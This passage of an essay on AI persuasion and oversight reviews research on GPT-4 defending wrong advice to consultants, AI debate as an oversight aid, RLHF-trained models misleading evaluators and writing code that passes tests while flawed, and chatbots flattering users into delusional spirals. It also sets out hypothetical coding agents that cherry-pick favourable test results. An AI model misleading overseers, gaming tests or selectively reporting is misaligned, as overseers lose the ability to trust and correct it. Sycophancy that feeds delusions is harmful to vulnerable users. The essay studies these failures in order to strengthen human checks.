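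Knowledge has the clearest direct support of the three defences, though it is only partial. Noticing deception seems to help, but few people manage it, and a general warning or label does not reliably make up for that. The case for looking things up is strong but indirect. It rests mainly on the conspiracy experiments, where corrections worked very well when someone else supplied the missing facts. Participants did not have to decide that a claim needed checking, find a reliable source and recognise the answer themselves.

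The other obstacle to checking claims is the time it takes. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory in a conversation of about five minutes. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 24 minutes. An engineer with a queue of requests will check only some of what an agent tells her, and if the agent has influenced which claims she doubts, she may check the wrong ones.

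## Experiments with people who check or judge AI work

The quickest way to check an AI system's claim is often to ask the system to justify it. In a 2023 experiment, employees of the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to justify its claims.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands it should invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* explains that the researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and documents.

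In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants tried to validate its advice. When first challenged, it kept its recommendation and added supporting statistics. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but didn't change its conclusion. If they continued, it mixed more kinds of appeal. It showed its calculations, called its errors minor, spoke of what "we" had found, and in one case blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

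Reports of the study disagree about its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The wider experiment involved 758 consultants. Of these, 373 worked on the brand task, 244 of them with access to GPT-4. The 72 are probably those among the 244 who questioned the model's answers. Walsh also reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. These more likely came from all 244, because 72 consultants would have had to send about 60 each, in a task that consultants with GPT-4 finished in under half an hour on average.

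Walsh does not say how many of the 72 consultants changed their answers after GPT-4 defended its own. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that people end up persuaded or just "beaten down enough" to accept the output. Being persuaded would be a change of belief and being beaten down would be compliance, but the logs alone don't show which happened. The study describes how GPT-4 argued but can't show what effect its arguments had, because the researchers did not give some consultants a version that admitted doubt.

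The wider experiment did assign access to GPT-4 at random. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also got an introduction to writing prompts. Persuasion under questioning can explain only part of this drop, because many people never questioned the model. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 27% of the consultants with GPT-4 handed it nearly the whole task, and 44% of these accepted its output without changing a word.

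The errors were also harder for other people to spot. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. Recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 averaged about 7, compared with 5.9 for the others, and AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A manager who reads only the final memo may therefore be more likely to miss an error than the consultant who wrote it, because the consultant also saw the interview notes.

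The consultants who got the most accurate results with GPT-4 used it only for limited help. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that 14% of those with access to the model asked it narrow questions and did the analysis themselves. One asked for the formula for a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. They did better than the 60% who worked through the whole task in conversation with GPT-4, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. The consultants chose how to work, so the narrow questioners may have been better at the task already. Still, unlike arguing with GPT-4, doing the calculation in Excel was an independent check. The engineer could likewise ask her coding agent how to simulate two overlapping retries, then run the simulation herself.

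The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and current models may admit mistakes more readily or defend them better. Downes (2026) makes this criticism and also argues that the task may not have a correct answer, but that seems unlikely because more than four in five consultants without AI reached the intended one. Downes's third criticism, that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, is fair, since "can you justify this?" is a request for supporting reasons. The consultants might have learned more by asking for the best case for a different brand.

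### One adviser or two

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers to a question. In consultancy, the researchers assign a single adviser an answer to defend, and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. In debate, a second adviser argues for the other answer.

This makes consultancy a harsh comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids forcing a consultant to argue for falsehoods, because that handicap alone could make debate look better. An ordinary coding agent is probably right much more than half the time. When debate beats consultancy, it shows that debate helps a judge who has no idea whether to trust the adviser. That case matters most for oversight, but it is not the usual one.

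The first two experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, usually science fiction. Each worker answered questions under three alternating conditions: with the story alone, with the story and short extracts that writers had chosen as evidence for each answer, and with the story, the extracts and the writers' arguments. Workers did best with the extracts and no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but this was unrelated to how well they did.

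The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, so the researchers added a round of rebuttals in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges were the best 16 of 32 candidates and had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were slightly less accurate with the arguments than without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

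In the next two experiments, the judges could not read the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hired experienced human debaters who had the text and could quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, who argued for three rounds with quotations as evidence. The last experiment in the table, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had no source text, and the debaters relied on what they already knew.

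| Experiment | Judges' access to the source text | Correct answers with debate | Correct answers in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with extracts but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | None | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | None | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Carro and colleagues | No source text | 57.6% | 48.8% with consultancy |

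The early and later results most likely differ because of what the judges could see for themselves. Judges who can't read the story learn a great deal from two opponents who each quote the parts that help their side. They have less to gain if they already have the story and the best extracts. Experiments with AI judges fit this explanation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for people. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

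Quotations also give judges a partial independent check, as long as debaters can't invent them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Michael and colleagues' human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent can undo this by quoting the missing passage. A second agent would probably help the engineer most with the module she has never read, where it could show her the lines the first agent left out.

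Michael and colleagues also compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones. Judges were more accurate with the human debaters in debate, but less accurate with them in consultancy, where a single persuader argues alone. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better when AI debaters were more persuasive. A skilled lone persuader can pull people towards either answer, but in these debates skill seems to have helped the truthful side more.

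It is unclear how far this trend continues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four games in which AI systems oversaw stronger ones. For a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded more often in debate than in the other games, but in every game they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger. More skilful debaters may help a judge only as long as the judge can follow their arguments.

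### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Overseers often have opinions before they hear any arguments, unlike readers answering a question about an unfamiliar story. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 and, in the conference version of the paper, climate change. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources, but the judges could not look at them. Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. Judges with mainstream views gained up to 15.2% in accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, while the sceptics gained only 4.7%, though they had more errors to correct.

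Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. About half the judges in each group began with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. For example, someone with the false belief that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept the specific claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The judges chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

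Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The gain looks better than it is because the debate judges started below chance. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, luck could explain both debate's 7.6-point lead over guessing and its 8.8-point lead over consultancy. The result is encouraging mainly because it agrees with the earlier ones.

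Judges who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Of all the judges who read a debate on the question they answered, 61.3% chose correctly. Of the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% chose correctly. A company could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, though one in four of the confident verdicts here was wrong. In the quiz with truthful and lying advisers, however, people became more confident overall without becoming more accurate.

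Letting judges decline to answer has a similar effect. In their two-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues first paid judges to answer if they were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%. Among judges who had read both arguments and rebuttals, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%. Correct answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, because the judges abstained three times as often. Accepting more abstentions to avoid errors makes sense when an engineer is deciding whether to delete customer records, but not for routine changes.

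Combining several people's verdicts may help more. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual judgments and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy. Judges who talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the conversation and 62.2% afterwards. Talking to other people helped prisoners and workshop guests resist pressure, but an overseer who only wants the right answer may do just as well by collecting colleagues' verdicts separately.

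Companies may want to replace the human judge with another AI system, and Walsh recommends "judge agents" that criticise other models' output. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weaker AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7%). Panels of different models did better, so three copies of one model do not amount to three independent opinions.

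### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In debate, the honest side must be able to show the judge where the other side goes wrong. In trials with human debaters at OpenAI around 2020, dishonest debaters had two ways to prevent this.

One problem in the trials was ambiguous language. A debater might call a change "safe", meaning that it won't crash, then, when challenged, claim to have meant that it won't charge anyone twice. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who worked on the trials, proposed a form of cross-examination in which an opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has gone since, so it can't adjust its definition. This is possible only with AI, because nobody can save a person's state of mind. AISI notes that Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination and lists testing its benefit with human participants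 as an open task.

The other, more serious problem is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that is very hard to find. Suppose the coding agent gives the engineer 50 steps of reasoning about timing, arguing that the payment service can do without the lock even at the busiest hour of the year. A second agent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If it challenges one step at random, it has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the bad one, and otherwise the engineer sees its objection fail. If it says only that some step must be wrong, it sounds just like a dishonest critic attacking a sound argument.

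The first agent may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning it may not expose a lie. The game with the hidden photograph is therefore too optimistic a model of debate, because the honest player in that game could see every pixel and always knew which claim to attack. A debater facing an obfuscated argument can be right about the conclusion without knowing where the other side went wrong.

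Researchers have since proposed a version called prover-estimator debate and worked out mathematically when it avoids the problem. In its agenda, AISI said nobody had yet tested it in practice and called for trials with people. Meanwhile, an overseer has reason to be wary of any long argument for a conclusion she can't test another way, even if no critic has found a mistake in the argument.

### Training on human approval

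The advisers in the debate experiments argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. A model can also learn to defend wrong answers while its developers are trying to make it more helpful. Companies commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people approve of, including wrong answers whose errors they miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to evaluate a model's answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the study compared answers from before and after the training. The training made the model better at convincing people, but not at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts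 and 18.3 on programming problems.

Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, it learned to defend false answers by picking out or inventing evidence and making consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, and some that were partly wrong still passed every test the evaluators had written. The evaluators had little time, and an engineer with a whole day might have caught more, but engineers who approve requests all evening also have little time for each one.

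The programming result also gives an engineer less reason to trust tests that she writes herself and runs on her own machine. The agent can't alter the results, but if training has rewarded it for passing the kinds of test that engineers usually write, it may have learned to make mistakes that those tests miss. Checks that nobody used in training would be safer, such as randomly generated payments or tests written by someone who looks for unusual faults.

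Later researchers have tried using debate in training itself. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was meant to reward) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate training therefore seems to reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. Both studies relied on AI feedback, so they don't show how much a model would learn to exploit human judges under the same training.

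### Proofs that a machine can check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways in which a human check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does it properly, or the person may make a mistake in doing it. The second kind of failure is likely in long arguments. Someone who judges each step correctly 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of judging 50 steps without a mistake.

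A computer can check some claims. In a machine-checked proof, someone first states the claim precisely in a formal language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof in the same language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof. The author's tone, confidence and persistence don't affect the result, and the checker tests every step whether the proof has 50 or 50,000. An obfuscated argument can't succeed here unless its author replaces the bad step with a valid one.

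Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most companies. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. An engineer can now realistically ask an agent to prove a claim about its code rather than argue for it.

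She still has to judge whether the agent has proved the right thing. One proof from the project covers a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. It doesn't cover wrong results, larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. The payment service could have a proof like this and still charge a customer twice, because that can happen when two retries run at the same time. Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove anything, so those proofs apply only to the repaired code, not to older copies people may still be running.

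A persuader can't argue with the proof checker, but it can influence which statement the engineer accepts. Suppose the agent proves that "no run of the retry code charges a customer more than once". Two overlapping runs could still each charge the customer once, so the statement is weaker than it sounds. She needs one that covers all runs together and specifies how the service distinguishes a repeated charge from a second purchase at the same price. The proof also depends on assumptions about systems outside the code, such as how the bank's system responds when a connection fails.

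Judging the statement is still much easier than judging the whole change. The statement might be half a page long, while the change is 900 lines. She can show the statement to a colleague who has never spoken to the agent. She could also write it herself before the agent begins work, so that the agent can't suggest an easier one. But a proof works only for claims that someone can state precisely, and it can't settle a question of values, such as how much risk to customers' records is acceptable.

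## Long and repeated contact with deployed chatbots

The engineer will work with her coding agent for months, but most experiments on persuasion and oversight last less than an hour. Evidence about longer contact comes from records of real conversations, from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and from a few trials that lasted several weeks.

### Users who hand over their judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

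To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then used written descriptions of each level to rate the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of distortion. The rates of severe distortion below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
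|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically left moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user left many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The severe rates measure the potential for harm, not confirmed harm. Someone who leaves every moral question to Claude may still get answers that fit their own values. The last column counts the moderate and severe conversations in which the user wrote something that suggested real harm, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. It probably misses many cases, because few people go back to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out.

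The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but under that standard a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Small errors also matter a lot because severe cases are rare. If Opus wrongly marked just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. The rate of 1 in 1,300 is also a share of conversations and can't be read as a share of people. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so a few people who talk to Claude all day may account for many of the cases.

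About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. The software figure offers the engineer limited reassurance, because Haiku had discarded purely technical conversations and the description of "none" for actions included help with technical tasks. If she let her agent decide whether the payment service needs its lock, the study might well have recorded nothing.

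Sharma and colleagues also had a model rate four circumstances that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on Claude in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an authority to obey in 1 in 3,900. Distortion was generally more common when these circumstances were more severe. But the same model rated both the circumstances and the distortion from the same text, which could explain some of the correlation.

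Users mostly got what they asked for in messages such as "am I wrong?" or "write this for me", and they usually accepted the answer. False beliefs tended to grow during a conversation because the user would suggest something, Claude would agree emphatically, and the user would build on that.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they also gave those with moderate or severe potential a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company that relies on complaints would therefore hear from overseers who regret approving a change, but not from those who still wrongly believe it was safe.

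Training directly on such ratings could reward distortion, but a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not clearly score distorting replies higher. Sharma and colleagues used this model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that might tempt a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. The share of replies that did so hardly changed, so this kind of training may do little to correct the problem.

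### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over many sessions. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in such a spiral. ChatGPT insisted that he had cracked cryptographic codes with newly invented mathematics and had become a risk to global security. Brooks now helps run a support group managed by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has documented almost 300 such cases.

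*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the project's website, about half by users and half by people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was that AI is conscious. About a third of the 185 users had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Isolation came up in 57% of reports, a broken relationship in 33% and a lost job in 17%. Four reports described a suicide.

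The reports are unverified, and people sent them because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the reports can't show how common spirals are or whether the chatbot caused them. OpenAI figures cited by Harrison Dupré indicate that at least 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of mania or psychosis. Many of them would have become ill even without a chatbot.

Chat logs are better evidence of what happened because they don't depend on memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 users, containing 391,562 messages. An AI model labelled each message, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time in a test sample. One user wrote or received 31% of the messages, so totals across the logs mostly reflect a few very heavy users.

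More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained what the researchers call sycophancy, though this included simply summarising what the user had said. A more informative figure is the 37.5% of messages that attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express it. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so they could not test how common these features are in ordinary conversations.

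One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from other people that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that what they had discovered put them in danger. The user had looked for outside evidence, as a careful overseer should, but then let the chatbot judge it.

The nine people interviewed for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) had often begun by using a chatbot for practical tasks, then moved on to seeking emotional support or developing grand theories with it. Some later publicised the results or pursued patents.

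Agreement alone can mislead people about a question with a right answer. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Chatbots told to supply evidence for whatever the person already thought made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, and ordinary chatbots had the same effect. Restricting a chatbot to facts may not prevent this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which that restriction made delusional spirals rarer but did not eliminate them.

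Much of the evidence on spirals comes from overlapping groups of people. The Human Line Project supplied all of Morrin's reports and some of Moore's logs, and Moore and colleagues say many of their participants also gave interviews to Yang's team. Members of a support group may learn to describe their experience as a "spiral", much as deprogrammed people learned to say they had been brainwashed.

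### What ended the episodes

Nobody seems to have studied systematically how spirals end. Of the 185 reports, only 8 mentioned recovery, 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, and most mentioned neither. The best account comes from the support group's moderators, who told Harrison Dupré that they had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Deprogrammers may also have benefited from working with people who already had doubts.

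Some people began to doubt what their chatbot had told them when they heard about someone else's spiral. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed he and ChatGPT were teaching AI models to feel empathy. At worst, he talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. It told him he was the only person qualified for this work. Then he saw Brooks on television and realised that ChatGPT had told both men very similar things. Each man's experience was an independent check on the other's, because ChatGPT could not change what it had already told someone else.

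Brooks finds that beliefs about mathematics or science can sometimes be proved wrong, whereas spiritual beliefs and conspiracy theories are much harder to shift. Dorothy Martin's followers likewise stopped believing in the flood predicted for a specific date but still believed in the messages from space. Some members of the support group relapse and return within days. Brooks says that others outside the group "don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they see their delusion everywhere. That would be close to conversion in the strict sense, although an illness that began or worsened during the spiral could also sustain the belief.

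### Trials lasting several weeks

Randomised trials can show how chatbots affect ordinary users, and the effects found so far are small. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where flattery could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship.

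The gap between people's willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one, on a seven-point scale. People who used the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70). They spent as much time with other people as before, and were no more certain of their views and no less willing to admit they might be wrong. Flattery therefore affected whom they wanted to consult more than how they judged their own opinions. When another 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% preferred the flattering one.

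Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested friendliness instead of flattery in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions behaved more like a friend, joking, expressing feelings and sharing confidences, and others behaved more like a formal tool.

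At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. Even so, people with friendly versions felt about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a formal one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

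The friendly versions also raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points, although the researchers had not told the model to argue for this. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had one conversation each, and a month later friendliness had made no clear difference to this belief. Repeated contact may therefore change a belief that a single conversation does not. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and any effect of the single conversation could have faded within the month.

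Other trials of chatbot companionship had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a chatbot every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, and another in which six weeks with a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being.

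Heavy use looks worse. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a longitudinal experiment linked it to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people. The link may also arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more. None of the trials came close to Nicholls's 20 hours a day, so they provide little evidence about the effects of such heavy use.

### How far chatbots resemble high-control groups

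Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, draws the comparison with brainwashing directly in her 2025 book *The Instability of Truth*. She coined the term "hyper-persuasion" for highly targeted techniques of influence in modern media, which people encounter in AI companions, among other places. In an interview about the book, she describes a process in which repeated shocks disorient people, who then hear only from certain sources. She thinks this process works more on emotions than on ideas, and that intelligence doesn't protect people from it.

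Her account explains some features of spirals well, such as the importance of feeling special. It fits less well on coercion, which she regards as a common element of brainwashing and hyper-persuasion, because users can close the chat window. Robbins and Anthony's objection to borrowing a theory based on prisoners therefore holds here too.

**Isolation.** The Unification Church controlled whom its workshop guests could talk to, and the Chinese captors withheld letters. A chatbot can do neither, but it can advise people to cut off contact with others. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a case from press reports in which a chatbot told a man to cut all his social ties and stop taking prescribed medication. Such advice seems to be rare, and people in the trial of flattering AI did not withdraw from others. Some of the people in Morrin's reports may also have been isolated before they started using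 a chatbot, since companionship was the most common reason for using one.

**Flattery** is the closest match. Members at Booneville showered guests with affection, and the chatbots in Moore's logs told users that their ideas would change the world. But the members were leading guests towards Moon's doctrine, while the chatbots mostly elaborated on ideas that users brought or that came up in conversation.

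**Dependence.** Members of high-control groups often relied on the group for housing, work and friends. Attachment in the chatbot trials was much weaker. Sharma and colleagues describe severe dependence, including people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, but such cases were rare.

After long contact with a chatbot, people can leave without losing a home or a job, but they may find it very hard to admit a mistake. Someone who has announced a discovery or lost a marriage over it may feel, like Charles Laughead, that they can't let themselves doubt. A chatbot's everyday usefulness can also make it hard to give up. A person quoted in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster from Yang's team, refused to give up chatbots because "I'm too productive with them". The engineer might feel the same about an agent she had stopped trusting.

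The comparison is weakest on intent, because most of these chatbots had no doctrine and no goal of converting anyone. The flattery probably came largely from training on human approval, and the persistence came from users who kept returning. Spirals therefore show that some people can reach extreme beliefs without a deliberate persuader, but they don't show how many people such a persuader could lead to a belief it chose.

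The two dangers also call for different checks. An agent that merely flatters the engineer may praise her whether she says she wants to remove the lock or keep it, and she can catch this by asking both ways in separate conversations. An agent that is trying to get the lock removed could give her the same answer each time, and that consistency might make her trust it more.

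## Models and arguments about a more capable persuader

The chatbots that drew people into delusional spirals mostly did not have the goal of convincing them of a particular belief. A persuader with such a goal, and with far more skill than today's AI systems, could be more dangerous, but nobody can test this yet. Economists have used mathematics to study the related problem of how far one party can influence another by choosing what the other learns. Some of the limits they have found hold however skilled the persuader is, as long as the listener reasons carefully.

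### How far evidence can move a careful listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether the defendant is guilty or not, and a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance of guilt, and she convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report its full result. The judge knows how he chose, and she updates her belief by Bayes's rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

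Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. After a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
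|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She has made no error of reasoning, because half of the people she convicts are guilty. But the investigation hasn't made her verdicts more accurate, since she gets 70 of the 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

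Her average belief has not moved. It is 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Anyone who reasons correctly should expect no change on average, because a judge who expected the evidence to raise her belief should have raised it already. The prosecutor gains by raising her belief just to the threshold for as many defendants as possible, while it falls to zero for others she would have acquitted anyway.

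Persuasion therefore has a ceiling. If a listener starts with a belief of *p* and acts only when it reaches *t*, no choice of evidence can make her act more often than *p* ÷ *t*. In the example this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, and even a superhuman prosecutor could not exceed it. A stricter judge, who convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, would lower the ceiling to 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about 3 of those convicted would be innocent instead of 30.

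A coding agent is in the prosecutor's position if it decides which tests to run on its own change. The engineer may see every result and still approve too many changes, because the agent picked tests that many unsafe changes would pass. She can protect herself by choosing the tests or by requiring more certainty before she approves a change.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result. A careful listener who suspects tampering is harder to persuade. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest, and gives the report less weight if the bank is too weak to guarantee it. A less careful listener may not discount the report.

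### Forgetting that someone chose the evidence

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that removing the lock is safe. The agent runs 20 different tests. Each has a 60% chance of going well if the change is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. The agent then shows her three good results and doesn't mention the other 17.

If she takes the three results at face value, each one doubles the odds that the change is safe. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. But the agent could find at least three good results for about 96% of unsafe changes, so finding three is almost no evidence that the change is safe. If she knew about all 20 tests and how the agent had chosen among them, her belief should rise only from 10% to just over 10%.

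The ceiling no longer applies if the engineer ignores this selection. With a threshold of 50%, a careful engineer would approve at most 20% of such changes (0.1 ÷ 0.5), whatever tests the agent designed. A fourth good result would raise a careless engineer's estimate that a change is safe to 64%, and the agent could find four good results for 89% of unsafe changes and almost every safe one. She would therefore approve about 90% of the agent's proposals.

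Many people do make this mistake. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and treated it as representative of the whole. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same mistake in an investment game where participants learned from other people's outcomes.

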